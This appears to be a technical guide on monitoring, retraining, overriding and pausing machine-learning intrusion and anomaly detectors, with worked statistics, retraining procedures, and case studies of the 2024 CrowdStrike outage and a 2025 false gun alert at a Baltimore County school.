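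An operator can estimate the detection rate from attacks that come to light through customers, the police, another security product or the damage they cause. If it learns of ten such attacks in a year and the detector had flagged six of them, the estimated detection rate is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 31% to 83%. The operator must leave out attacks that it discovered because of the detector's own alert, since those would automatically count as successes. Even then, the estimate may be too high, because attacks that other people notice are often the more obvious ones. Some attacks surface months later, so the operator has to keep the detector's old scores and correct its earlier estimates.

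### Detecting drift without labels

Test attacks take effort, so many operators also want an automatic warning that needs no labels. The usual method is to compare recent data with a reference period. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) lists several such comparisons that researchers use to trigger an alarm or retraining. A common one is the population stability index, or PSI. It divides the values into bins and compares the share in each bin:

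PSI = Σ (*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ) × ln(*p*ᵢ/*q*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the share of reference values in bin *i*, and *q*ᵢ is the share of recent values. Suppose that 70% of a detector's scores were low, 20% medium and 10% high during the reference period, and that the shares are now 50%, 30% and 20%. The three bins contribute about 0.07, 0.04 and 0.07, so the PSI is about 0.18. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.10 indicates a negligible shift, 0.10 to 0.25 a moderate one and anything higher a severe one.

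OWAD, a method by Han and colleagues, compares scores in a related way. Raw scores often crowd into a narrow range, such as 0.9 to 1.0, so OWAD first replaces each score with its approximate rank among normal scores. It then measures how much the old and new distributions differ and tests whether chance could explain the difference. To do this, it pools the old and new scores, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often those groups differ as much as the original ones. On network data from two different years, this test found a clear change with ranked scores but not with raw ones.

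OWAD correctly reported a shift on the two power-grid devices with thousands of false alerts. On a third device, false alerts rose from 14 in the first week to 79 in the eighteenth, but OWAD reported no shift. The paper doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps only the few most extreme scores had changed, which would hardly affect a comparison of all scores. An operator should also track the share of events above the alert threshold, since those events create the workload.

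Monitoring a detector's inputs isn't enough to track its performance. In the SWaT test by Shi and colleagues, four of the five detectors flagged about 80% of later normal readings, while the fifth flagged only 1.3%. A check for changes in the plant's readings would have given the same result for all five, so it couldn't have shown which detectors were raising the false alarms.

### False alarms from drift tests

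Drift tests can raise false alarms. In *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring in which nothing changed. With 50 records a day, a population stability index (PSI) alarm set at 0.2 went off on all 30 days. With 200 records a day, it went off on an average of 1.6 days, and with 300 it never went off.

Random variation explains most of this. With ten bins and a large reference sample, the PSI of an unchanged feature averages about 9/*n* for *n* recent records. That is 0.045 for 200 records but 0.18 for 50, which is almost at the alarm limit. Singh's data also had 14 features, each of which could set off an alarm.

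The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, raised far fewer false alarms in Singh's simulation, on at most 0.4 days out of 30, but operators should expect more. At the usual 5% level, the test should raise a false alarm on about 1.5 days in 30 for a single feature, and on about half of all days for 14 independent features with no correction. Singh recommends a stricter limit when there are many features, though this makes the test more likely to miss small changes. The reported false alarms are identical with and without this correction, possibly because the program already applied it by default. The data also came from a population census, not a security system.

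Very large samples cause the opposite problem. If an operator compares two days with 1,000,000 events each, a difference of only about 0.2 percentage points between the distributions is significant under the KS test. Such a small change may not affect detection, so the operator needs to set a minimum size of change as well as test for significance.

Control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production, suit numbers that the operator already counts every day. The simplest chart raises an alarm when a daily value is more than three standard deviations from its usual mean. If a detector normally raises 100 alerts a day with a standard deviation of 10, the limits are 70 and 130. A fall to 40 deserves as much attention as a rise to 160, because it may mean that a sensor has stopped sending data. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and Yang, 2025)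 adapts the same statistical approach to models whose correct answers aren't immediately available.

A slow increase to 115 alerts a day would stay within those limits. A cumulative chart can catch it by keeping a running total of each day's count minus, say, 105, and resetting to zero whenever the total would become negative. At 115 alerts a day, the total grows by ten a day and passes a limit of 50 on the sixth day. For normally distributed values, the simple chart gives a false alarm about once in 370 days. An operator with 45 independent charts would get one about every eight days.

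None of these methods can reliably detect a change in the attacks themselves, so they can't replace test attacks, even when a monitor reports no drift. On the example network, 20 malicious events make up 0.002% of a day's traffic. Even if all 20 changed completely, the KS statistic would move by at most 0.002 percentage points, about a hundredth of what the test can detect. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a similar limit in fraud detection, where criminals can change their methods while keeping their transactions statistically similar to legitimate ones. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark by Lukats and colleagues that confirmed this limit for fully unlabelled methods.

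### The performance log

A performance log keeps these measurements together so that staff can see what else changed when one got worse. The limits below are starting points for an operator to adjust and don't come from a standard.

| What to record | Review | Investigate when |
|---|---|---|
| Versions of the model, threshold and feature software | At every change | Stored events get new scores without an announced update |
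| Inputs and scores | Daily | A data source goes silent, or the PSI of the scores stays above 0.25 for two weeks |
| False alerts and precision, by alert type | Weekly | False alerts exceed the alert budget for a week or pass a control limit |
| Detection of test attacks, by attack family | Monthly | The detector twice misses a test that it used to catch |
| Delay from the start of each test to the alert | After each test | An alert arrives too late for staff to act |
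| Downtime of the detector and its sensors | Daily | An outage lasts longer than agreed, or nobody notices it |
| Attacks found by other means | At once | The detector missed one |

Precision should be reported with the number of false alerts, because it falls when real attacks become rarer, even if the detector hasn't changed. Measured precision can also change if new analysts judge alerts differently. Having two people independently judge the same small sample of alerts each month would reveal such differences.

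Downtime reduces the number of attacks an operator catches. A detector that catches 85% of attacks while running but is down for 36 hours in a 30-day month catches only about 81% overall, if attacks are equally likely at any hour. Tests should therefore run at random times, and a test during an outage should count as a miss.

Storing scores costs little compared with staff time. At 100 bytes per event, a network with 1,000,000 events a day produces about 36 gigabytes of scores and version numbers a year. If the operator also stores the inputs, they can check how the detector scored an attack discovered months later. Inputs take more space and may contain personal data, so the operator has to decide how long to keep them.

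### When to start an investigation

An operator shouldn't wait for statistical proof of a decline before investigating. Suppose it requires a detection rate of 80% and runs 60 tests a quarter. If it waited until the whole 95% interval was below 80%, it wouldn't investigate until the detector caught 41 or fewer of the 60, an observed rate of 68% or less.

A more sensitive rule is to investigate whenever the detector catches fewer than 48 of the 60. If the true rate is still 85%, this rule triggers a needless investigation in about 11% of quarters, or roughly once every two years. If the true rate has fallen to 75%, the rule triggers an investigation about 77% of the time. An operator that must reliably detect a decline of that size within a quarter needs more tests or a higher limit.

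Some results call for an investigation the first time they occur, such as a missed real attack, a sensor that stops sending data, or a change in the scores of stored events that the vendor can't explain. Staff can first check whether all data sources are working and whether stored events still get their old scores, since these checks are the quickest. They can then repeat the failed tests and look at recent changes to the network or plant. If they confirm that performance has declined, the operator has to decide whether to retrain the detector or pause it.

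## Retraining and updating a detector

Retraining fits a detector to newer data. It can help when normal activity or attacks have changed, but not when a sensor has failed. It also produces an untested model to replace one that the operator has tested.

### One retraining cycle

Suppose the company with the example network introduces a remote-support tool that connects to hundreds of laptops every night. The detector flags these connections, and false alerts rise from 1,000 to 2,500 a day. The table shows how the company might handle this. The roles and limits are examples, but whoever trains the model shouldn't also approve its release.

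| Step | Who approves it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Head of the security operations centre | The cause is a failed sensor, a vendor's change or temporary work |
| Choice of data | Security lead and network owner | An open investigation or data of unknown origin |
| Labelling | Senior analyst | Two analysts often disagree about the same events |
| Training | Model engineer or vendor | Results vary widely between random seeds |
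| Comparison with the old model | Someone who didn't train the new one | The new model misses a dangerous attack that the old one catches, or exceeds the alert budget |
| Parallel trial | Head of the security operations centre | Missed test attacks, crashes or too many false alerts |
| Staged release | The same person, plus the plant manager in a plant | Any of these problems in the current stage |
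| Rollback | The person on duty, without asking first | The old model no longer runs with the current software |

The company might train on the last twelve weeks and hold back the newest week for the comparison. It leaves out two days when an intruder was active. Analysts check the new connections against support tickets before labeling them harmless, because an attacker could use the same tool.

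The old and new models score the same events, with thresholds set so that both produce the same number of false alerts. Otherwise the new model might catch more attacks only because it raises more alerts. The test data should include the attack families from the original leave-one-family-out test and every real or staged attack since then. If the old model catches 50 of 60 attacks and the new one catches 52, the new one may have gained eight detections and lost six, so the report has to list each gain and loss.

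In the parallel trial, the new model scores live data but its alerts go only to a log, while the old model continues to alert the analysts. Staff can concentrate on events where the two models disagree. The example network produces 14 million events in two weeks, which is enough to measure false alerts well. Those events may include few or no real attacks, so the trial also needs staged ones.

A staged release starts with a small group of machines and moves to larger ones if nothing goes wrong. A fault that affects one machine in 1,000 has about a 10% chance of appearing among the first 100 machines, but a 95% chance among 3,000. A stage that lasts a week may also miss a fault that appears only during the monthly inventory run.

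To roll back an update, the operator needs the old model, its threshold and the software that computes its features. With the new threshold, the old model could produce far too many alerts or almost none. Staff should then run the old model on the events recorded while the new one was in use, in case the new one missed an attack.

### When a detector learns an intrusion as normal

In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (August 2026), Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues measured how badly attack data harms anomaly detectors when it is mixed into their normal training readings. They trained 11 detectors on normal readings from the SWaT water treatment testbed, then trained them again on contaminated data.

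They contaminated the training data in three ways. They added randomly chosen attack samples as if they were normal, added the attack samples closest to the average normal reading, or added small random noise to normal samples. The number of added or altered samples was 1%, 3%, 5% or 10% of the size of the clean training set. With three random seeds, this made 396 contaminated runs and 33 clean ones. They did not alter the test data, about 12% of which came from attacks.

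The table shows nine of the detectors. The last column is the clean F1 score minus the largest drop across all kinds and amounts of contamination.

| Detector | What makes a reading suspicious | F1, clean training data | F1, worst contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of a sequence | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor | Fewer close neighbours than its neighbours have | 0.88 | 0.22 |
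| Angle-based detection | Unusual angles to nearby readings | 0.87 | 0.20 |
| Autoencoder | Poor reconstruction of one reading | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class support vector machine | Position outside a learned boundary | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | Poor fit to the main patterns | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Histograms | Rare values of single sensors | 0.77 | 0.76 |
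| Isolation forest | Easy to separate from other readings | 0.73 | 0.73 |

A program that flagged every sample would have an F1 of about 0.22, so the three detectors at or near 0.20 had become useless. Even when random attack samples made up only 1% of the training data, the nearest-neighbour detector's F1 fell from 0.85 to 0.34 and the LSTM autoencoder's from 0.88 to 0.44. In three days of training data, 1% is about 43 minutes.

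The nearest-neighbour result arises because, once the training data contains attack samples, similar attack readings have close neighbours and look normal. PCA summarises the whole training set, so a few bad samples change it less. But Ozbek and colleagues cite earlier work by Rubinstein and others in which deliberately designed contamination distorted PCA-based detectors. PCA's stability in this test is therefore better evidence that it resists accidental contamination than that it resists a skilled attacker. The noise had little effect, though the study tested only one low noise level.

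For most of the detectors, a random split put samples from the same attacks in both the contamination and the test data, so a test sample might have been recorded a second after one the detector had learned as normal. This setup resembles an intrusion that continues after retraining, but it doesn't show that the detector would miss a different attack. The researchers also set thresholds using clean data with labelled attacks, which an operator with an undiscovered intruder may not have. The study covers one dataset, and the researchers tuned some detectors much more thoroughly than others.

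### Clean reference data and dated backups

Clean reference data combines a recording the operator has good reason to trust, such as one made just after an inspection, with known attacks. The operator stores it outside the monitored network and tests every new model on it. If a new model no longer flags an attack in the reference data, its training data may have contained something similar. The test can't reveal contamination by an attack unlike any in the reference data, or an intruder already present during the recording. The recording of normal operation also becomes outdated as the plant changes.

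Dated backups of a detector's model help an operator recover from an intrusion. If investigators find in October that an intruder entered in June, the operator can restore the May model, discard or clean the data recorded since June, and retrain. The May model will raise false alerts about legitimate changes made since then. If the operator keeps only the last three monthly backups, all of them date from after the break-in. CISA and its partners recommend defining a known good state for a plant, so that staff can tell when to restore from a backup.

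### Forgotten attacks

Retraining on recent data can also make a detector worse at finding older attacks, because the new data may contain no examples of them. The closest evidence comes from alert screeners, which filter existing alerts before they reach an analyst. *STRAL* (Ndichu and Ozawa, 2026) compared a frozen screener with one that requested labels and updated itself when its scores shifted.

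The largest of the four alert streams had about 845,000 alerts, of which 16,077 were labelled important, though not all of those were confirmed attacks. The adaptive screener found 40.3% of the important alerts and the frozen one 36.1%. The adaptive screener caught 3,000 important alerts that the frozen one had missed, but it missed about 2,330 that the frozen one had caught, or 40.1% of the frozen screener's detections. False alerts rose by 151%. Each update trained only on newly labelled alerts, which may explain part of the loss.

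On two much smaller streams, the adaptive screener lost no detections and reduced false alerts from 14 to 11 and from 6 to 5.

Ndichu and Ozawa also tested a guard that rejected any update that raised false alerts or lowered the detection rate on stored, labelled alerts. On the largest stream, the guarded screener made the same decisions as the frozen one but requested 3,550 labels, which would take about 590 hours at ten minutes each. On another stream, the guard cut false alerts from 522 to 471 but lost two detections.

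The guard compares totals, so it would accept an update that starts detecting one attack but stops detecting another. An operator can reduce this risk by keeping examples of every known attack family in the training data and by comparing the old and new models attack by attack.

### Planned changes that look like drift

A waterworks might close one of its two filter lines for two weeks of cleaning and send all the water through the other. Flows and pressures change, the drift monitor raises an alarm, and an automatic system retrains the detector on data from this temporary arrangement. When the first line reopens, the detector flags normal operation as anomalous. It may also have learned to accept pressures that would be dangerous outside the cleaning period.

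The person who approves retraining therefore needs the maintenance calendar. During temporary work, the waterworks can keep the old model and have staff check the affected sensors by other means. After a permanent change, it can retrain once the new operations have settled. If the same change recurs every summer, a separate model for that mode may be better.

### Spending limited labelling time

If analysts have ten hours a week for labeling and need ten minutes per event, they can label 60 events a week. On the example network, where one event in 50,000 is malicious, analysts who picked events at random would label a malicious one about once every 16 years. Operators therefore use active learning, in which software chooses the events whose labels should improve the model most.

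Labelling usually focuses on events near the threshold, where the model is least certain. But *Generative Active Adaptation for Drifting and Imbalanced Network Intrusion Detection* (2025) warns that models often misclassify rare attacks with high confidence, so this method never selects them. STRAL assigns half of its labels to alerts near the threshold and half to those with the highest scores, so it also misses attacks that the model confidently scores as harmless. An operator could reserve ten of its 60 labels for randomly chosen low-scoring events and add the records of its staged attacks, whose labels it already knows.

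More labels can make a detector much more accurate, but labelling takes time. In a preliminary test in *ALPHA* (2025), a support vector machine's accuracy at finding anomalies in network logs rose from 73.8% with 500 labelled records to 95.1% with 5,000. At ten minutes each, the extra 4,500 labels would take 750 hours.

*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (2026) evaluates eight ways of choosing samples for people to label and two semi-supervised methods, which also learn from unlabelled samples. On Android and Windows malware, combining the two approaches performed about as well as full retraining and, in the best case, cut labelling costs by 90%. However, network events may be harder to label than malware files. A semi-supervised method can also reinforce the model's own mistakes if it treats the model's guesses as correct labels.

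### Scheduled, triggered or continuous retraining

Scheduled retraining, for example every quarter, makes the work predictable, but it can come months too late or during temporary maintenance. Triggered retraining starts when there are signs of drift or performance falls. Continuous retraining updates the model as data arrives. It adapts fastest, but it leaves little time to compare the new model with the old one and helps an attacker who increases malicious activity slowly.

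*Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) compares no retraining, periodic retraining and three kinds of triggered retraining across four types of model and 20 combinations of malware families, for a total of 400 experiments. The trigger that generally worked best draws a boundary around typical samples and starts retraining when the ratio of samples outside it to samples inside changes.

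Triggered retraining was far more accurate than no retraining. It was only slightly less accurate than periodic retraining and needed fewer retrained models. The result may not carry over to network detectors, because attacks are usually too rare in network traffic for a change in them to set off a drift alarm. A network operator should therefore also retrain when the detector starts missing staged attacks.

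A safety-critical plant has good reason to freeze its detector. The acceptance test applies to one model, so any retraining requires repeating at least part of the test. If the plant runs steadily, retraining on newer data may add little accuracy while giving an intruder another chance to contaminate the model. The plant could retrain only at planned shutdowns, when engineers have time to test the new model and can delay the restart if something is wrong.

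A frozen model can't adjust when the plant changes, and false alarms can then multiply, as they did on SWaT. CISA and its partners recommend refining models continuously with new plant data and validating them in simulated environments before deployment. Operators who freeze a detector still have to monitor it and set a limit beyond which they will retrain it early. Sometimes a new threshold is enough, which is a much smaller change to test than a new model.

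### The CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024

Even an operator that never retrains its detector may receive updates from the vendor. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released new detection content for its Falcon sensor, a program that detects attacks on customers' computers, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. By then the update had crashed Windows machines around the world, more than 8.5 million of them according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site.

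CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a new type of detection rule, introduced in February 2024, that had 21 fields when the sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The mismatch caused no crash while the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts anything, because the sensor then did not try to read the missing value. Both the automated tests and the first rules sent to customers used a wildcard in that field.

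On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field. The program that checked rules before release was written for a sensor that supplied 21 values, so it approved the rule. The sensor supplied only 20, so it tried to read past the end of its list. Part of the sensor runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, so the error crashed Windows itself.

According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released the rule because it trusted the checking program, the rule type had passed a stress test in March, and earlier rules had worked. An operator could make the same mistake by approving a retrained model because the last three caused no trouble.

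The faulty content was a detection rule, not a trained model. CrowdStrike delivers its AI models with full versions of the sensor. Those versions already went out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Detection content went out without staging, so a customer who had kept an older sensor version as a precaution could still receive the faulty rule if that version was 7.11 or later.

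Withdrawing the content protected machines that hadn't yet received it but could not repair those that had crashed. By 29 July, about 99% of the usual number of Windows sensors were online. If the content had first gone to 1% of the affected machines and the crashes had stopped the release, about 85,000 machines would have failed instead of 8.5 million.

### What vendors changed

CrowdStrike corrected the number of values, made the sensor check the length of its list, and began testing every new rule individually. It also began releasing detection content in stages, checking for crashes and sudden increases in false positives before moving to each larger group. CrowdStrike's *One Year Later* (2025) adds that customers can set different schedules for test systems, workstations and critical machines, or lock machines to a particular content version. A sensor that crashes repeatedly now switches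 to a safe mode.

Microsoft's *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (2025) describes new requirements for security vendors in its partner programme to release updates gradually, monitor the effects and test their response to incidents. Microsoft also announced a preview of a way to run security products outside the kernel, where a fault is less likely to crash the machine. CrowdStrike supports the work but still considers kernel access critical, because attackers operate there too.

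Microsoft releases Defender updates to one group of machines at a time, checking false positives and reliability in each group before moving to the next. Customers can also create their own groups, and Microsoft suggests putting less valuable machines in the early ones.

The drawback of delaying updates is that a sensor recognises the newest attack patterns later, as heise online's *One year after the Crowdstrike disaster* points out. Operators also need to check which updates a delay covers. A sample policy for critical systems in CrowdStrike's developer documentation delays sensor-operations content by 72 hours but adds no delay to rapid-response content, the type that failed on 19 July 2024. Delaying it by two hours would have been enough to avoid the crash.

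## Overriding, pausing and replacing a detector

A vendor can withdraw a faulty update, but only the operator's own staff can stop a detector that has begun to disconnect the wrong machines. The damage it does before they stop it depends on which actions the operator allowed it to take on its own.

### Five degrees of authority

A detector can have anything from no power to act to complete freedom. For the laptop that contacted 400 machines at 2:10 a.m., the options look like this:

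| Degree | What the system does | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|
| Inform | Shows the alert | The laptop stays connected |
| Recommend | Shows the alert and advises disconnecting the laptop | The laptop stays connected |
| Act after approval | Prepares the disconnection and waits for an analyst to confirm it | The laptop stays connected |
| Act unless vetoed | Announces that it will disconnect the laptop in five minutes | The laptop goes offline after five minutes |
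| Act alone | Disconnects the laptop and then reports it | The laptop stays offline |

The last column matters most at night. If analysts see only 60% of the announcements within five minutes, the system acts alone in the other 40% of cases, regardless of how the policy describes it. Approval can also become a formality when an analyst has to confirm hundreds of actions per shift, and automation bias makes this more likely.

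### Disconnecting a laptop or stopping a pump

An operator should assign authority for each action separately, because one detector may be able to trigger both trivial and dangerous actions. The decision should depend on whether staff can reverse the action, how much harm it would do if the alert were false, and how soon an attack would do damage if nobody acted.

For actions whose harm is mainly financial, these can go into a formula. Let *p* be the share of such alerts that are real, *W* the cost of acting on a false one, and *D* the extra damage a real attack does while the system waits for a person. If that person would judge every alert correctly, acting at once is cheaper when

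*D* > *W* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

On the example network, (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 53. If wrongly disconnecting a laptop costs $100, automatic disconnection is justified only when the delay would cost more than about $5,300 per attack. At a precision of 50%, the delay would only have to cost more than $100. An operator can therefore set a second, higher threshold for automatic action and leave alerts between the two thresholds to analysts.

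The formula works badly for a pump. Suppose a detector flags small, repeated increases in the chlorine dose at a waterworks. If the alert is real, leaving the pump on may put too much chlorine in the water. If it is false, stopping the pump sends out water without disinfectant, and restarting the pump can't treat the water that has already left. Staff could instead keep the pump running but block remote commands to it, so that an attacker can't change the dose, then take a water sample and set the dose by hand.

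An operator might end up with a list like this one, which is only an example:

| Action | Reversal | Harm if the alert is false | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disconnect an ordinary office laptop | Minutes | One person loses some work | Act alone, up to a fixed number per hour |
| Disable an employee's account | Minutes | One person can't sign in anywhere | Act unless vetoed |
| Disconnect the mail server | Minutes, plus delayed mail | The whole company loses e-mail | Act after approval |
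| Block remote commands to the dosing pump | Minutes | Staff must adjust the dose on site | Act after approval |
| Stop the dosing pump | Not for water already sent out | Customers may receive untreated water | Recommend |

"An ordinary office laptop" needs a definition, since the same command might cut off a machine that engineers use to control the plant. The list should exclude such machines by name.

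CISA and its partners advise operators to limit the use of AI to actively control operational technology (OT) without a human in the loop, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. They also say that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in OT.

### The case for letting the detector act

Waiting for a person to approve a response can be more dangerous than letting the system act on its own. Suppose malicious software starts on one laptop and doubles the number of machines it controls every two minutes. It will control 32 machines by the time an analyst finishes a ten-minute check, and 1,024 after twenty minutes. A system that disconnects the first laptop within ten seconds might prevent it from spreading at all. CISA and its partners expect attacks that use AI to become more common, and every minute defenders spend on approval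 helps an attacker whose software chooses its next step in seconds.

Wrongly disconnecting a laptop can do little harm. If a detector does this to thirty laptops a day, for fifteen minutes each, employees lose seven and a half hours of work, far less than they would lose if the company couldn't operate for a week. People also overlook alerts, as Target's staff did in 2013 after they had switched off automatic deletion of malicious files.

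This is a strong case for disconnecting office laptops automatically if false alerts are rare enough. The case for broader powers is weaker because an automated detector can also make mistakes quickly. If each false alert on the first power-grid device had triggered an action, staff would have had 1,027 wrong actions to undo in the ninth week. An attacker might also provoke the response, for example by sending traffic that appears to come from an important server so that the system disconnects that server.

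A limit on the number of automatic actions reduces both risks. If the system may disconnect at most ten laptops an hour, an eleventh alert pages the person on duty instead. Early disconnections should usually keep a real outbreak below the limit, so reaching it suggests that either the response isn't containing the attack or the detector is wrong. Either problem needs a person's attention quickly.

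In a plant, the need for speed doesn't by itself justify giving an AI detector control. The safety instrumented system already acts within moments, and engineers can test its simple rules far more thoroughly than a learned model.

### Six controls

Staff need finer controls than an on/off switch, because switching off the whole detector to correct one mistake would also stop its other alerts. Products name and combine these controls differently, so the operator should check what each one does.

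| Control | What it changes | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Reject one alert | Marks the alert as false | The detector, and often any action that the alert has already triggered |
| Undo an action | Reconnects the laptop or restores the account | The detector, which may repeat the action at the next alert |
| Suppress an alert type | Hides matching alerts from analysts | Scoring, and possibly automatic actions based on the hidden alerts |
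| Switch off automatic response | Makes every new action depend on a person | Scoring, alerts and the effects of earlier actions |
| Pause the model | Stops new scores and alerts | Sensors, recording and other detectors |
| Move to the fallback | Puts older rules, limit alarms or manual checks in charge | Everything that doesn't depend on the model |

Rejecting an alert and undoing its effects are often separate steps. After an alert about a laptop, the system might have disconnected it, disabled its owner's account and blocked an outside address. An analyst who reconnects the laptop may forget to re-enable the account, so the alert should list every action it triggered, with a way to reverse each. Some actions can't be fully reversed. If the system deleted a file instead of moving it to a protected folder, staff can recover it only from a backup.

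Before pausing the model, staff also need to know what else relies on it. CISA and its partners recommend keeping an inventory of AI components and the components that depend on them. Otherwise, a program that waits for the detector's score might also stop working without anyone noticing.

When the detector itself seems to be at fault, switching off automatic response is usually the best first step, because it prevents further wrong actions without losing any alerts. Pausing the detector makes sense if its alerts have become useless or the model is slowing down the machines it runs on. An operator may be able to roll back to an earlier model instead of pausing for long.

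### Suppression rules that outlive their reason

Overloaded analysts tend to suppress too many alerts. Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression rules among the ways analysts cope with a steady stream of poor alerts.

Suppose the company's nightly inventory tool keeps setting off the "internal scan" alert. An analyst could suppress all internal scan alerts, but that would also hide the laptop's 400 connections. A narrower rule would suppress alerts only for scans from the inventory server between 2:00 and 2:30 a.m. for the next 90 days. This rule would still miss an intruder who used that server during that half hour, but the laptop's connections would still raise an alert.

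The expiry date keeps old rules from piling up. A team that adds four rules a week and removes none has 208 after a year. If each rule expires after 90 days unless someone renews it, about 51 are active at any time. Each rule also needs a named owner and a written reason, so the person asked to renew it can tell whether the inventory tool still exists.

An operator should count a staged attack as detected only if the alert reaches an analyst. For example, if a detector flags all 60 test attacks in a quarter but suppression rules hide the alerts for nine of them, the effective detection rate is 85%. The hidden alerts should stay in the log so that investigators can find them after an attack.

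### Blindness during a pause

On the example network, the detector flags 19 of the day's 20 malicious events. If the fallback rules flag eight, a twelve-hour pause loses about five or six alerts about malicious events. The operator can recover some of these alerts by recording data during the pause and scoring it later. They will arrive too late to stop the first steps of an attack, but may still reveal an intruder who remains in the network.

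Often the best way to pause a detector is to keep the model running but send its alerts only to a log. Engineers can then compare its scores with the fallback's alerts and see whether a repair has worked. If the model is crashing machines, however, they have to stop it completely.

Someone has to decide beforehand when to pause a detector and when to resume it. CISA and its partners recommend thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's output falls below a required level of performance or safety. An operator could pause the detector if its false alerts exceed three times the alert budget for two hours, and resume it only after it passes the stored test attacks.

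### An intruder at the pause button

An intruder with an administrator's stolen password could pause the detector, copy the company's files and switch the detector back on. Adding a rule that suppresses alerts about the intruder's own program would be less conspicuous. Both controls therefore need stronger protection than an ordinary password, such as a separate account and a physical security key.

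Protecting the controls too heavily could also leave staff unable to stop a dangerous action. The operator can resolve this by setting different requirements for different controls. One analyst on duty should be able to switch off automatic response immediately, because monitoring continues without it. Stopping the model for more than an hour, or adding a broad suppression rule, could require a second person. In a plant, staff also need to be able to take local control of the equipment when the network or the sign-in system is down.

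Every use of these controls should alert someone who isn't on that shift and create a record on a separate system that the administrator can't edit. The record should include who used the control, when, why and when the change is due to end. CISA and its partners recommend logging an AI system's actions under an identity distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. Investigators could then tell whether a person or the AI system changed a setting.

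An intruder without access to the detector may still get it paused by triggering hundreds of false alerts until the staff grow tired and pause it themselves. A pause that follows a sudden flood of alerts is therefore a good reason to watch the fallback more closely.

### Can people still take over?

Advice on human takeover is easier to find than measurements of it. CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, misread its output, or overlook safety-related information the AI missed. They recommend that staff practise using other sources of information, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. They give no figures for how fast manual skills fade or how long a takeover takes.

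Research on security operations centres has a similar gap. The measures Ndichu and colleagues recommend for studies of alert screening include the time analysts need to investigate an alert, but not the time they need to stop or undo a wrong action. An operator therefore has little basis for assuming that its staff could take over in time, and should measure how long they need.

In the acceptance test, the latest useful alarm for the filling tank came at 20 minutes, because staff needed the remaining ten minutes to close the valve by hand. If a drill shows that staff also take four minutes to notice the alarm and six to decide what to do, the alarm has to come within ten minutes. If a year without practice then raises the time for closing the valve from ten minutes to 16, the alarm has to come within four minutes.

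Most sites can't hold enough drills to measure accurately how often staff choose the wrong control. Staff who choose the right one in all ten drills could still have a true error rate of up to 26%. A few drills are more useful for finding missing permissions and unclear instructions.

### The cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, an AI camera system mistook a snack bag for a gun outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The system, from Omnilert, searches video from the district's existing cameras for firearms. Reviewers had already cancelled the alert when police confronted students with guns drawn.

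Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the county police and a councilman, describes the intended procedure for handling alerts. Trained staff in the district's safety department review each alert, then either validate it and notify the police or cancel it, after which nobody takes further action. Other administrators receive the alerts and cancellations only for awareness.

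The statement also gives the sequence of events that evening:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert's system issues the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two district safety officials and a police department representative review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who calls the local precinct |
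| 7:23 p.m. | The first police officer arrives, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The review took about two minutes and was correct. The principal made the call 11 minutes later. The Baltimore Banner reported on an investigation by Maryland's Inspector General for Education that explains how the principal missed the cancellation. The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and enlarged the image on a phone. According to the investigators, zooming in could make a user overlook the later text about the cancellation. The principal said they noticed it only after speaking with police, who had by then cleared the school grounds.

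The control that failed was the rejection of a single alert. Rejecting it changed its status in Omnilert's system and sent out a notice, but didn't stop anyone from acting on the original image. The principal and the resource officer could reach the police without going through the safety department. Three reviewers had ruled out a possible gun, but the report that reached the responding officers described a person with a weapon.

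A lawsuit that four students filed in November 2026 adds details that no court has yet tested. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun, Sending Armed Police After Four*, the students allege that the alert showed 90% confidence and that Omnilert's monitoring team approved the image before forwarding it. They also allege that the principal sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who passed it to the police, and that officers handcuffed and searched all four students. If the screenshot account is right, even correcting the alert's page would not have updated the image the police received.

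The organisations involved at first described the technology as working. In CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school has Baltimore County leaders calling*, an Omnilert spokesperson said the system "operated as designed" because it had flagged a possible threat and sent it for human review. That fairly describes the software up to 7:06, but the procedure as a whole still sent armed police to students with a bag of crisps. In a later statement, reported in TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026), Omnilert apologised to the students and said a cancelled alert needs to stay cancelled. The district still defends its use of the system.

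Better training could help. The district told investigators that it had trained administrators before activating the system, but the Inspector General couldn't verify this because the district supplied no attendance logs. The investigators recommended training twice a year, using Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and reviewing how many people receive alerts. Fifteen people had received this alert, ten of them from the police department. WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color when mistaking* reports that the investigators also found that the district loses control over alert notifications once police are involved.

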